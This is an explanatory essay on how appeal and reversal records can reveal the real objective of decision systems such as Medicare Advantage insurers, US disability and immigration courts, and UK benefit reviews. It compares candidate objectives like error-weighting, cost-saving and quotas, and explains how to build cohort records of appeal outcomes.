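# What appeal reversals reveal about the real objective of a decision system

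## Appeals, reversals and the idea of an effective objective

Government agencies, immigration courts and health insurers decide millions of requests a year for things like disability benefits, asylum or a stay in a nursing facility. People who are refused can usually appeal, and many of those who appeal win. Auditors, courts and researchers study these wins because an appeal is one of the few places where an outsider can compare two decisions on the same request. They can also try to infer from the pattern of wins what the body that made the first decisions is really trying to achieve.

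A *decision system* is the people, rules and software that grant or deny requests in large numbers, and its *operator* is the agency or company that runs it and is responsible for it. The *appeal rate* is the share of denials that people appeal. The *reversal rate*, which insurers call the overturn rate, is the share of decided appeals that change the outcome in the appellant's favour. A *wrongful denial* refuses a request that met the governing rules on the facts, and a *wrongful grant* approves a request that did not.

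Medicare Advantage is the part of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, in which private plans receive a fixed sum per member and arrange the care. Many services need prior authorization, which is the plan's approval in advance. The US health department's Office of Inspector General found in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) that when patients appealed nursing facility denials by naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, plans overturned 97 percent of them. Across all the plans in the review, patients appealed fewer than one in five nursing facility denials.

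One explanation is that the contractor is careless. The Inspector General leaned toward this view when it questioned whether contractors get enough training and oversight, and urged Medicare's administrators to fix breakdowns in first reviews. The other common explanation is that the system denies care to save money. AHA (2024), the American hospitals' trade association, reported that a US Senate subcommittee investigated the three largest insurers for "intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits". A plan on a fixed payment keeps what it does not spend, and *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an earlier study by the same Inspector General, treated that incentive as a central concern. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that insurers blame faulty paperwork from doctors. It also noted the investigators'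 caveat that their data cannot show which denials were inappropriate.

### The ladder of appeal

In outline, a refused applicant can ask the same organisation to review the decision, then appeal to an independent tribunal, and then to a court. Real appeal systems differ from this outline in ways that affect how strong a reversal is as evidence.

*Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, a Texas Law Review article that grew out of a two-year study of disability litigation, describes the appeals process for US Social Security disability claims. If the agency denies a claim and denies it again on reconsideration, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency. The claimant can then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council and, after that, to a federal district court. Administrative law judges decided 629,337 claims in 2013,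 spending about two and a half hours on each. Federal courts review about 3 percent of administrative law judges' decisions.

In the US immigration courts, the first decision-maker is often already a judge, but one employed by the Department of Justice. The immigrant can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which belongs to the same department, and then to a federal court of appeals, which is the first independent tribunal to review the case. NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) records that the department published a final rule on appeals to the Board on 17 November 2026, effective 17 December. The immigration lawyer Brian Lerner writes in *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17* (2026) that the deadline for appeal will fall from 30 days to 10, and that the Board has held that it cannot extend the deadline even for people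 with a good excuse. AILA's *Federal Court Blocks Key Portions of IFR Changing BIA Appellate Procedures* (2026) reported that in March a federal court had blocked the 10-day deadline in an interim version of the rule, along with its provisions for dismissing appeals summarily.

A Medicare Advantage patient appeals first to the plan that issued the denial. If the plan upholds it, an independent review entity reviews the case. Further appeals go to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and then the federal courts. The 97 percent figure therefore describes plans overturning decisions made in their own name, before any outside body had ruled on them.

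A claimant in England or Wales who wants to challenge a decision on a UK disability benefit, such as Personal Independence Payment, must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider it, a step called mandatory reconsideration. The claimant can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the department. The tribunal decides the case afresh and can hear new evidence about the claimant's condition at the time of the original decision. Further appeals, to the Upper Tribunal and then the Court of Appeal, are limited to points of law.

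### What an effective objective is

The *effective objective* of a decision system is the goal that best predicts what the system does, including how it responds when incentives change. Each candidate goal implies a probability that the system will deny a request, given everything in the request's file (*x*) and the incentives in force (*e*), such as the penalty for a wrongful denial or the cost of handling an appeal. The effective objective is the candidate whose probabilities are closest to the actual decisions across the range of *x* and *e*.

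The *e* matters because two goals can imply the same decisions until conditions change. An insurer that wants accurate decisions under a strict reading of the rules and one that wants to spend less might refuse the same patients this year. If a regulator then doubles the fine for wrongful denials, only the second has a reason to refuse fewer patients. The definition also depends on the list of candidate goals. The best goal on a poor list may predict decisions badly, and some systems may have no stable goal.

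The *stated objective* is the system's purpose as set out in law, in a contract or by its operator. An auditor who checks it learns little about the effective objective. For example, Pifer Parduhn (November 2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, described a company review of how UnitedHealthcare develops the medical policies behind its approvals and denials. The review did not examine how staff apply those policies.

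Designers' intent is also distinct, and often there is no single intent. Aashish Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes*, points out that an institution's founders may have wanted one thing and its present leaders another, while the staff pursue some mixture of promotion, reform and keeping the place running. An average of those goals may be a goal that nobody holds.

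When a decision system includes software, it also has the target that engineers trained the model on, such as the probability that a defendant will miss a court date. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that a deployed model works as a change of policy inside an institution, so its accuracy on the training target does not determine what the institution ends up doing. The paper cites a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers were given a tool for recommending employment programmes and largely ignored it. The software's own behaviour can also differ from its training target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that training a system with a reward does not establish that it maximises that reward in use.

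Economists call the practice of inferring goals from behaviour "revealed preference", an idea Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded the pears on sale, her choice reveals that she prefers the apples, whatever she tells an interviewer. This inference depends on knowing what else was available. If the shop had no pears, her choice reveals nothing. Similarly, if a claims reviewer had ten minutes and half a file, a bad denial reveals little about what the reviewer values. Observed behaviour is also a limited guide to how an agent will act in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives these limits formally for agents that act on a model of the world.

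### Whether the purpose of a system is what it does

The British management consultant Stafford Beer put the idea more bluntly in his maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisations. *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID* (Harish, 2022) quotes him as writing, "A good observer will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". One of his examples was a car company that was slow to supply spare parts. For the company, the arrangement might have been a way to tie up less capital in stock, but to Beer, who was waiting for his car, it was a system for not supplying spare parts.

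Critics of insurers and agencies routinely reason this way. The main objection comes from Scott Alexander, who in 2025 applied the maxim on his blog Astral Codex Ten to cases where it leads to silly conclusions. It implies that a cancer hospital exists to cure two-thirds of its patients, and that New York runs its buses in order to put four billion pounds of carbon dioxide into the air. In fact, the hospital is trying to cure everyone but cancer is hard to cure, and the emissions are a side effect of running the buses. Alexander argued that, in practice, people pick whichever result of a system they like least and claim it was the purpose.

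In reply, Reddy separates hard problems from bad incentives. An institution's results reveal little about its purpose when even a well-designed institution would fail, as with cancer, but they reveal a good deal when it could get different results by changing what it rewards and punishes, and does not. Reddy also holds that goals are mental states and so belong to people, while purposes belong to systems. We can tell what a thermostat is for without finding an intention in it, because its mechanism responds whenever the room drifts from the set temperature.

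Another reader, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed testing whether the system would happily switch to an option that kept the good effect and dropped the bad one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander liked the test but pointed out that a charity's board might make the switch while its chief executive would not. His own criterion was how well a proposed purpose predicts what the system will do. If someone offers the hospital a cheap and easy way to raise its cure rate, it will eventually adopt it, but it will throw out anyone who offers a way to bring the rate back down to 66 percent. Those are the responses one would predict from a goal of curing as many patients as possible, not from a goal of curing two-thirds.

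Alexander has the stronger argument about the maxim as Beer worded it, but his hospital example and Reddy's thermostat example support much the same idea, that a system's purpose is whatever best predicts how it will respond to a change. This is the definition of an effective objective, and the inference from reversals relies on it. Identifying an effective objective requires no access to anyone's mind, and the definition doesn't count side effects as purposes. It does require more evidence than a table of outcomes from a single year, which doesn't show how the system responds to changes.

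### From reversals to an objective

Inferring a system's effective objective from appeal records requires showing that reversals mark errors, that errors among the people who appealed are evidence about errors among everyone the system refused, and that the resulting pattern of errors fits one objective better than its rivals. Each of these steps can fail even if the others hold.

A reversal may not show that the first decision was an error, because the appeal may have succeeded on evidence that the first decision-maker never saw. Insurers give this explanation when they blame paperwork, but it is not always true. HHS Office of Inspector General (2022) reviewers found that some files which plans had called too thin already contained enough to support approval. The reviewer may also apply a different *threshold* for how likely a request must look to be valid before it succeeds. *Rethinking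 Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* explains that federal judges see only the disability denials that claimants chose to bring them, so a claim that looked weak to the administrative law judge can look better than average in court. The article still concludes that the courts probably spot flawed decisions fairly well, partly because they have more time. It quotes the agency's chief judge as conceding that most of the decisions the courts sent back had violated agency policy.

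Some wins are *remands*, which send the case back for a new decision. By a 2007 government estimate, about a third of disability claimants who won a remand in court still did not get benefits. Others are *concessions*, in which the operator gives way before an independent body rules, and their value as evidence depends on why it gave way. Social Security's lawyers ask for a voluntary remand in about 15 percent of court cases, and only when they and the Appeals Council agree that they cannot defend the decision under the agency's own policy, which is close to an admission of error. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that plans may prefer to overturn a denial rather than risk the independent reviewer disagreeing with them, which would hurt their star rating, a public quality score. If so, a reversal rate near 100 percent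 could include many denials that the plan still thought correct.

**From the people who appealed to everyone refused.** The *wrongful-denial rate* is the share of all denials, appealed or not, that are wrongful. If *a* is the appeal rate, *p* the wrongful share among appealed denials and *q* the wrongful share among the rest, then

wrongful-denial rate = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

and appeal records contain nothing direct about *q*. Suppose a system issues 1,000 denials, people appeal 200, and 180 of those prove wrongful. If every denial that went unchallenged was sound, the wrongful-denial rate is 18 percent. If every one of them was wrongful, it is 98 percent.

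The true value depends on *selection*, the process that makes appealed cases differ from the rest. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make *q* smaller than *p*. But people also give up for reasons that have little to do with merit. A disability claimant may have spent more than 1,000 days on a claim before reaching a federal court, and long detention pushes immigrants to accept removal. The direct way to learn *q* is a *random re-review*, a fresh decision on a random sample of cases whether or not anyone appealed.

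Appeal records mostly leave out wrongful grants, because people rarely appeal approvals they asked for. These errors can be expensive. One estimate put the eventual cost of wrongly allowed US disability benefits from 2005 to 2014 at $72 billion. Investigators need data on both wrongful grants and wrongful denials to work out a system's *error-cost ratio*, which is how heavily it weighs one against the other. Even with both, a high wrongful-denial rate could come from hard cases, overworked staff, a strict threshold that the legislature chose, or a wish to save money. Investigators can distinguish these explanations only when something changes, such as the budget or the penalty for error, and they have to be sure that the change did not also alter who appeals. For example, a 10-day appeal deadline can reduce the number of reversals without improving first decisions.

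## Writing down the possible objectives and what each predicts

Investigators should list the possible objectives before opening the appeal records, along with what each one predicts and which findings would count against it. Those who read the records first will almost always find an explanation that fits. A 97 percent overturn rate can be explained by greed, haste or incompetence, and an investigator's opinion of insurers may decide which one they choose. The list has to include dull explanations such as ordinary error, because an investigator who tests only sinister explanations will end up choosing one of them.

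Listing the objectives first also exposes an assumption about the records. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the outcome decision-makers care about, which often can't be observed, from the proxy recorded in the data. For example, a hospital may care about medical need but have records only of treatment costs. In appeal data, "reversed" is a proxy for "wrongly denied". Anyone who scores a system by its reversals assumes that its objective was to reach the decisions the appeal body would reach, which is only one of the possible objectives.

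### Weighing the two kinds of error

Start with a system that tries to keep the total cost of its mistakes as low as possible. Let *p* now stand for the probability, given the file, that a request is valid. Let *c_G* be the cost of a wrongful grant and *c_D* the cost of a wrongful denial, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A grant turns out to be wrongful with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c_G*. The expected cost of a denial is *p* × *c_D*. Granting is the better choice when

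(1 − *p*) × *c_G* ≤ *p* × *c_D*

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *c_G* / (*c_G* + *c_D*)

The right-hand side is the system's threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the rule for software that sorts cases into two classes, but the arithmetic is the same when a caseworker decides without software.

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the system grants every request that is at least as likely to be valid as not. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out that ordinary classification, which ignores how much harm each error does, uses the same threshold. If a wrongful grant is four times as bad as a wrongful denial, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. That system will refuse a request with a 75 percent chance of being valid, as its objective requires. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large credit card payment even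 though the payment is probably legitimate.

Only the ratio of the costs affects the threshold. Costs of 4 and 1 produce the same decisions as costs of 4,000 and 1,000, so even perfect data on decisions could reveal at most that ratio. The costs also have to be measured from the same baseline, and Elkan found a published dataset on German loans in which they are not. With benefits, the same mistake would be to charge a system 1,000 for paying an invalid claim and also credit it with 1,000 for refusing one, which counts the same money twice. If a wrongful denial also costs 1,000, the double counting moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67.

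The threshold rule can produce many reversals without anyone misjudging a case. Suppose a system uses a threshold of 0.8, the appeal body uses 0.5, and both arrive at the same *p* from the same file. The appeal body will then reverse every denial it reviews with a *p* between 0.5 and 0.8. If most appeals fall in that range, most will succeed.

### Saving money

A system that only wants to spend less asks a different question, which is how much it can expect to keep by refusing. Take a valid claim worth *v*. Let *a* be the chance that this claimant appeals a denial, *r* the chance that the appeal succeeds, and *k* the operator's cost of handling it. If the claimant does not appeal, the operator keeps *v*. If the claimant appeals and loses, the operator keeps *v* but pays *k*. If the claimant appeals and wins, it pays both *v* and *k*. Compared with paying the claim at once, the expected gain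 from denying it is

*v*(1 − *a* × *r*) − *a* × *k*

Suppose the claim is worth $1,000 (*v*), an appeal costs the operator $200 to handle (*k*), and 90 percent of appeals against wrongful denials succeed (*r*). If one claimant in ten appeals, the operator gains $890 on average from each wrongful denial. If half appeal, it gains $450. The gain reaches zero when the share of claimants who appeal, *a*, equals *v*/(*v* × *r* + *k*), which here is 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91.

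At low appeal rates, losing appeals is a weak deterrent. If one claimant in ten appeals, raising the success rate from 90 to 100 percent costs the operator only $10 per denial. The break-even appeal rate also depends on the size of the claim. For a $100 claim, it falls to about 0.34. For a $10,000 claim, there is no break-even rate, because the operator gains $800 on average even if every claimant appeals. An operator with this objective would therefore pay small claims promptly and resist large ones, unless people with large claims were enough more likely to appeal and win to remove the advantage.

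The formula assumes that an operator that loses an appeal owes only what it should have paid originally. That was once the general rule for private insurance. NAMIC, an insurance trade body, describes a nineteenth-century common law rule that limited damages to the policy amount, even when the insurer broke the contract on purpose, and excluded interest and legal expenses. US courts later expanded insurers' liability for handling claims in bad faith. A penalty of *f* for each reversal reduces the gain by a further *a* × *r* × *f*. In the $1,000 example, a penalty of $1,000 lowers the break-even point from 0.91 to 0.5.

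Under this rule, a claim's validity matters only because it affects the chances of appeal and reversal. Refusing an invalid claim is even more profitable than refusing a valid one, since an appeal is more likely to fail, so an insurer that followed only this rule would refuse nearly every claim. Real insurers don't, presumably because customers would leave and regulators would step in. A more realistic version adds a penalty for each refusal and predicts that insurers will mostly refuse expensive claims from people who seem unlikely to appeal.

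### Four more candidates

If managers judge an office by how many cases it closes, the office will lean toward whichever outcome takes less time. In US disability hearings, that outcome is a grant. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* reports that staff spend about eight hours drafting a denial, on top of the judge's own time. In immigration courts, one of the quickest ways to finish a case is a removal order *in absentia*, which a judge can issue when the immigrant misses a hearing. The same pressure for speed could therefore raise the grant rate in one system and the denial rate in another. An investigator has to find out how long each outcome takes before predicting which one the office will favor.

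Some decision-makers may mainly want to avoid reversal. Unlike an operator trying to save money, they would try to keep *a* × *r* low whatever the claim is worth. Where only applicants can appeal, a grant is always safe, and a denial is safe if the applicant will not appeal or if the written reasons are thorough enough to survive review. The pressure to avoid reversal is weak in some systems. According to *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, federal courts send back only 2 to 3 percent of disability denials, so a disability judge who cared only about how many were sent back would have almost no reason to worry. Disability judges may still care what federal judges think of them, and a later section looks at evidence that some adjudicators do change their decisions to avoid reversal.

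A denial target fixes the share of requests that staff must refuse. Suppose the target is 40 percent and only 30 percent of requests are invalid. Even staff who ranked every request perfectly would have to refuse 10 valid requests in every 100, and a quarter of their denials would be wrongful. If later applicants were stronger, a system following the threshold rule would refuse fewer people, while one with a denial target would refuse just as many and make more wrongful denials.

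The last candidate is inaccuracy, in which the system uses a sensible threshold but estimates *p* badly because staff are rushed, records are missing or the software is poor. A model is *calibrated* if, among the requests it scores at 0.7, 70 percent really are valid. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed threshold no longer guarantees error rates when a model's probabilities are badly calibrated or overconfident. Poor calibration can also look like strictness. If a model scores requests at 0.5 when they are 80 percent likely to be valid, a system with a threshold of 0.6 will refuse all of them, although nobody chose a harsh rule. Errors that don't consistently favor either outcome should produce wrongful grants as well as wrongful denials, which is one reason to look for both.

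### What the candidates predict

To keep the predictions simple, each row of the table assumes the system has only one objective. The fifth column shows whether people who seemed unlikely to appeal would be wrongly denied more often than others with equally strong requests. The last column shows what would happen to first decisions if appealing became cheaper or easier.

| Objective | Denial rate | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Wrongful denials and the chance of appeal | If appeals become cheaper |
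|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing errors | Rises with the cost placed on wrongful grants | No clear prediction | Low if the appeal body shares the threshold, high if its threshold is lower | No link | First decisions stay the same |
| Saving money | High, above all for expensive claims | Low, because refusals fall on people unlikely to appeal | High when valid claims reach appeal | More wrongful denials among people unlikely to appeal | Fewer wrongful denials, once appeals are common enough to make them unprofitable |
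| Speed or a case quota | Moves toward the quicker outcome | No clear prediction | High if denials are the quicker outcome | No link | Little change, unless appeals add to the same staff's workload |
| Avoiding reversal | Low where only applicants can appeal | Low | Low | More wrongful denials among people unlikely to appeal | Fewer denials, or better-defended ones |
| Denial target | Stays at the target | No clear prediction | Rises as the target exceeds the share of invalid requests | No link, unless staff meet the target with people who will not appeal | Denial rate stays the same |
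| Plain inaccuracy | Depends on which way the errors lean | No clear prediction | Depends on the error rate and on who appeals | No link | First decisions stay the same |

Five of the six objectives can produce the same reversal rate. Suppose five systems each issue 1,000 denials, face 100 appeals and lose 90 of them. In the first, staff deny 90 valid claims by honest mistake. All 90 of those applicants appeal, along with 10 whose denials were sound, so the wrongful-denial rate is 9 percent. The second refuses 900 valid claims to save money. One applicant in ten appeals, whether or not the claim was valid, so the wrongful-denial rate is 90 percent. The third has to refuse 500 valid requests to meet a target, and 90 of those reach appeal. The fourth sets its approval threshold at 0.8 while the appeal body uses 0.5, and 90 of the 100 appealed cases fall between the two. The fifth has a case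 quota and could get the same result because denials are quicker to write than approvals.

Only the objective of avoiding reversal predicts a low reversal rate, and even then the prediction depends on the stage of appeal. A plan that overturns its own denials to keep them from reaching an outside reviewer, as KFF suggested some Medicare plans may do, would have a high reversal rate at the first stage and few reversals at later stages.

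The last two columns separate the candidates better, but each has a weakness. Wrongful denials may cluster among people unlikely to appeal even if nobody intends it, because an applicant without a lawyer or a helpful doctor may send in a thin file, which leads to mistakes, and may also be less likely to appeal. A response to easier appeals is harder to explain innocently, but the absence of one proves little. In the $1,000 example, tripling the appeal rate from 10 to 30 percent cuts the gain from a wrongful denial from $890 to $670, so an operator intent on saving money would still deny the claim.

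### Evidence from quotas and targets

Quotas and targets are useful for testing these predictions because managers often write them down and introduce them on a known date. In October 2007 the chief judge at the US Social Security Administration set each administrative law judge a goal of 500 to 700 decisions a year, when 56 percent were deciding fewer than 500. The judges' union sued, arguing that the goal was really a quota and pushed judges to award benefits. A claimant has no reason to appeal an award, so a judge can write it with less care and in less time than a denial.

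Judge Richard Posner (2015), in *Association of Administrative, et al v. Carolyn Colvin*, ruled against the union for a federal appeals court. He acknowledged evidence that the judges who decided the most cases also awarded benefits in a higher share of them. But he called any such increase an "unintended and presumably unwanted byproduct" of an effort to speed up decisions. The disability trust fund was running out, and the agency was under pressure to award less. The distinction between intended and unintended effects settled the legal question. The two possible objectives also predict different award rates, since a wish to save money should have pushed awards down, while pressure for speed should have pushed them up because awards were quicker.

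The evidence is only a correlation, though, and judges who are inclined to grant may work faster. The union's own president, Randall Frye, said in an interview relayed by Courthouse News that he had never awarded benefits just to clear a case and could not name a judge who had. A judge would have good reason to keep quiet about such a colleague, so his answer is weak evidence. Posner's opinion contains a better test, although he offered it as a legal argument. He wrote that if the agency hired more judges and each had more time, the share of denials might rise, which is what the speed explanation predicts.

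Immigration courts provide stronger evidence, because a quota took effect there on a known date and records exist from before and after. From October 2018, the first Trump administration required each immigration judge to complete 700 cases a year and to have less than 15 percent of them sent back on appeal. Judges ordered removal *in absentia* at 13.4 percent of hearings in the year before the quota and 18.3 percent in the year after. Among decisions on the merits, the share ending in removal rose from 30.7 to 38.8 percent. Some of these increases may have had other causes, but matching each decision with earlier ones by the same judge in similar cases still leaves increases of about 1 percentage point for *in absentia* orders and 2.2 points for orders on the merits, or nearly 12,000 extra removal orders in a year.

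These figures show that the policy changed decisions, but several objectives could explain how. An order *in absentia* is quick, and an immigrant cannot appeal it directly, so it helps both a judge who wants to close cases and one who wants to avoid reversal. Differences between judges suggest another motive. Judges registered as Democrats became 3.6 points more likely to order removal on the merits, while those registered as Republicans showed no detectable change. Time pressure alone gives both groups a reason to hurry, so the gap makes more sense if judges also believed that the administration wanted removals, and if many of the Republicans were already deciding cases the way they thought it preferred.

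The government dropped the individual quotas in October 2021. In September 2025, *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* (Owen, 2025) set goals for whole courts instead, such as finishing 95 percent of detained immigrants' cases within 60 days. In it, Sirce Owen, acting director of the agency that runs the immigration courts, rejected the word "quotas" for the earlier measures and argued that 700 cases had never been an unreasonable number, since judges averaged about 958 in fiscal year 2024 with no individual requirement. That average is a fair response to the claim that nobody could meet the number, but it doesn't show whether the requirement changed how judges ruled.

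Speed and denials have since risen together. The agency, EOIR (2026), announced that it had completed a record of nearly 974,000 cases in fiscal year 2026. The Associated Press, in *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (2026), reported that the administration was packing courtrooms and giving people less notice of hearings. Shorter notice leaves less time to find a lawyer or gather evidence, so a drive for speed alone could produce more removals. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that speed is the whole explanation. TRAC, a nonpartisan group that analyses government records, found that the share of asylum applications granted had already fallen from over 50 percent to 32 percent under President Biden, mostly after the individual quotas had ended.

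According to TRAC, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs in the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, equal to 38 percent of those employed in 2024. New judges cannot account for all of the increase in denials. Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three-quarters also became more likely to deny asylum, by an average of 33 percentage points. Fired judges told NOTUS, a news site, that fear of dismissal pushed their colleagues toward deportation orders. One of them, Emmett Soper, said the same facts could often support either a grant or a denial. Such pressure would act like an unwritten denial target. But TRAC cautions that a judge's denial rate also depends on current policy and the kinds of cases the judge hears, and both can change over five years.

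A written target can be ambiguous too. In 2017 the UK Department for Work and Pensions disclosed the measures it used for mandatory reconsideration, the internal review that comes before a tribunal appeal. *KPI's for mandatory reconsideration*, a thread on a forum for welfare advisers, quotes the measures, which were that staff should clear 90 percent of reviews within the target time and that "80% of the original decisions are to be upheld". The Independent's *Department for Work and Pensions 'has outrageous target'* reported critics' view that the department was telling staff to reject four appeals in five. The minister Sarah Newton (2017), in *Social Security Benefits*, replied that the 80 percent figure had never been a target and was used only to identify places where first decisions might be poor. A month later Baroness Buscombe (2018), answering another parliamentary question in *Social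 Security Benefits*, said the department had stopped using the figure because of the confusion.

If the figure was a check on quality, the share of decisions upheld should have dropped whenever first decisions got worse, and managers should have stepped in to improve them. If reviewers treated it as a target, that share should have stayed near 80 percent whatever the quality of first decisions, leaving more errors for the tribunal to correct. Disability Rights UK's *Victory for claimants as Government agrees to reform PIP & ESA process* reported that a parliamentary committee had heard of "pressure to turn out numbers" and of reviews that rubber-stamped the first decision. That testimony favours the second explanation, but a proper test would need figures from individual offices showing how reviewers responded when the quality of first decisions changed.

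## Building the record of decisions, appeals and outcomes

To test one objective against another, an investigator needs to know what happened to each request, from the first decision to the last appeal. Operators usually publish only rates, and two people can correctly calculate very different reversal rates from the same cases.

### The minimum table

The best record has one row for each request and a date for every event. If the operator will release only totals, the following totals are the minimum needed, shown with invented figures.

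| Entry | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | Everything that applicants asked for |
| Denials | 2,000 | Full and partial refusals |
| Appeals filed | 400 | First-stage appeals against those denials |
| Withdrawn | 40 | The appellant dropped the appeal |
| Dismissed | 30 | The appeal body closed the case without looking at its merits |
| Conceded | 80 | The operator gave way before an independent body ruled |
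| Pending | 10 | No ruling yet |
| Decided | 240 | The appeal body ruled |
| Reversed in full | 90 | The appellant won everything |
| Reversed in part | 20 | The appellant won something, such as a shorter stay |
| Remanded | 50 | The case went back for a new decision |
| Upheld | 80 | The denial stood |
| Final outcome of remands | 33 granted, 17 refused | What the new decisions were |

Appellants won 110 of the 240 decided appeals, or 46 percent, if only outright reversals, full or partial, count as wins. The rate rises to 67 percent if every remand also counts as a win, and to 75 percent if concessions are then added to both the wins and the total. Dividing the 110 outright reversals by all 400 appeals filed gives 28 percent.

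The most useful version counts the outright reversals and the 33 remands that ended in a grant, which gives 60 percent. It also takes the longest to obtain, because someone has to follow every remand to its final outcome. Each row should also record the reasons for the denial and any reversal, who decided the case, what software they used and whether new evidence arrived on appeal.

### Following a cohort of claims

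A *period count* covers everything that happened in one year, whenever the claims began. A *cohort* is all the claims filed in one year, which the investigator follows until they finish. Period counts are quicker to produce. The Social Security Administration's *National New Court Cases and Court Remand Activity FY 2025* is a period count of the new court cases and court remands that the agency received, disposed of and still had pending in the fiscal year. Dividing remands by new cases does not give a reversal rate, because many of the remands come from lawsuits that claimants filed in earlier years. Dividing by "dispositions" is worse, because a new court case can count as disposed of once the agency has prepared the records for the court, before any judge has ruled.

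These ratios mislead most when the number of appeals is changing quickly. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* reports that immigration appeals to the federal courts rose from 1,760 in 2001 to 12,349 in 2005, after the government sped up reviews at the Board of Immigration Appeals. Even if the courts had kept ruling for immigrants at the same rate, each year's wins divided by that year's filings would have fallen, because the wins came from earlier, smaller groups of appeals.

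A cohort avoids this problem but takes more work. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a US benefit for disabled, blind and older people with little money. The Social Security Administration's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026) explains that building the agency's file of SSI disability claims takes about 200 steps and usually two to four months. One difficulty is that many source records do not include the claimant's application date.

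A cohort is also misleading until most of its cases have finished. In mid-2025, nearly a third of the 1.02 million adult claims filed in 2024 were still waiting for a first decision or a ruling on appeal, according to the Social Security Administration's *Single-Year Tables Consistent With the 2026 SSI Annual Report* (2026). The agency generally processes grants faster than denials, so early grant rates tend to be too high. In the matching table for children, grants made up 63.1 percent of first decisions for 2025 applicants, compared with 48.1 percent for 2024 and 45.3 percent for 2023. The increase is weak evidence that the agency has become more generous, because 38 percent of the 2025 claims had no first decision yet.

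Early results can also be too low. In the Social Security Administration's *SSI Annual Statistical Report, 2025*, the grant rate at hearings and later stages is 49.9 percent for people who applied in 2022, 50.0 percent for 2023 and 38.8 percent for 2024. But the 2024 rate covers only 10,265 decisions, compared with 149,107 for 2022. A 2024 claim is counted only if it got through two earlier stages and a hearing by July 2025, which is unusually fast. Some of these claims may have been dismissed quickly because the claimant appealed late or missed the hearing, and the report counts such dismissals as denials.

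An investigator can wait for the cohort to finish, which means studying decisions that are several years old. Or they can compare cohorts at the same age, for instance by the share of claims granted within 18 months of filing. This gives an earlier warning, but the comparison is misleading if the agency starts working faster or slower.

### How the rate changes with the stage of appeal

People who applied for SSI in 2021 are a good group to study because fewer than 1 percent of their claims were still pending in mid-2025. They also applied after the end of an experiment in which ten states skipped the reconsideration stage.

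| Stage | Decisions | Grants | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 1,131,693 | 393,392 | 34.8% |
| Reconsideration | 319,830 | 48,188 | 15.1% |
| Hearing or above | 181,840 | 86,868 | 47.8% |

The reversal rate was 15 percent at reconsideration and 48 percent at the next stage, so the agency's defenders and critics could each truthfully cite a figure that suits them. Pooling all the appeal decisions gives 27 percent. Counting claims instead of decisions gives 42 percent, since about 135,000 of the 320,000 claims that went to reconsideration won there or later. Those 135,000 claims are 18 percent of all first denials. The difference between the two stages could come from the reviewers, from new evidence or from which claimants persisted, and the counts alone cannot show which.

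The bottom row also combines administrative law judges' decisions, the Appeals Council's decisions and claims that came back from the federal courts. Someone who lost at a hearing, won a remand in court and then won a second hearing is counted only as a grant, so the row cannot show how often judges' decisions fail in court.

How remands are treated matters most in the federal courts, because they rarely award benefits themselves. In most of the country, when a court finds that a judge gave poor reasons for rejecting a doctor's opinion, it sends the case back for the judge to decide again. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has a stricter rule. If the judge gave no adequate reason for rejecting the doctor's evidence, the court accepts that evidence as true and, if it establishes a disability, orders the agency to pay benefits.

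From 2011 to 2015 the federal courts remanded 43 percent of Social Security appeals. The reversal rate is very low if only outright awards count as reversals, and at least 43 percent if remands count too. The government estimated in 2007 that two-thirds of remanded claimants eventually get benefits. If that held for these years, about 28 percent of the people who sued got benefits through a remand. These figures don't establish how far a remand shows that the original decision was wrong.

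### What insurers have to publish

Outsiders often have to rely on what the operator publishes. A 2024 US regulation requires many health insurers to post figures on prior authorization every year, and the first set, for 2025, was due by 31 March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the figures from the largest insurers. The regulation requires insurers to report the percentages of requests they approved and denied, the percentage of standard requests they approved after appeal, and the average and median time to a decision. It does not require them to report the number of requests or appeals.

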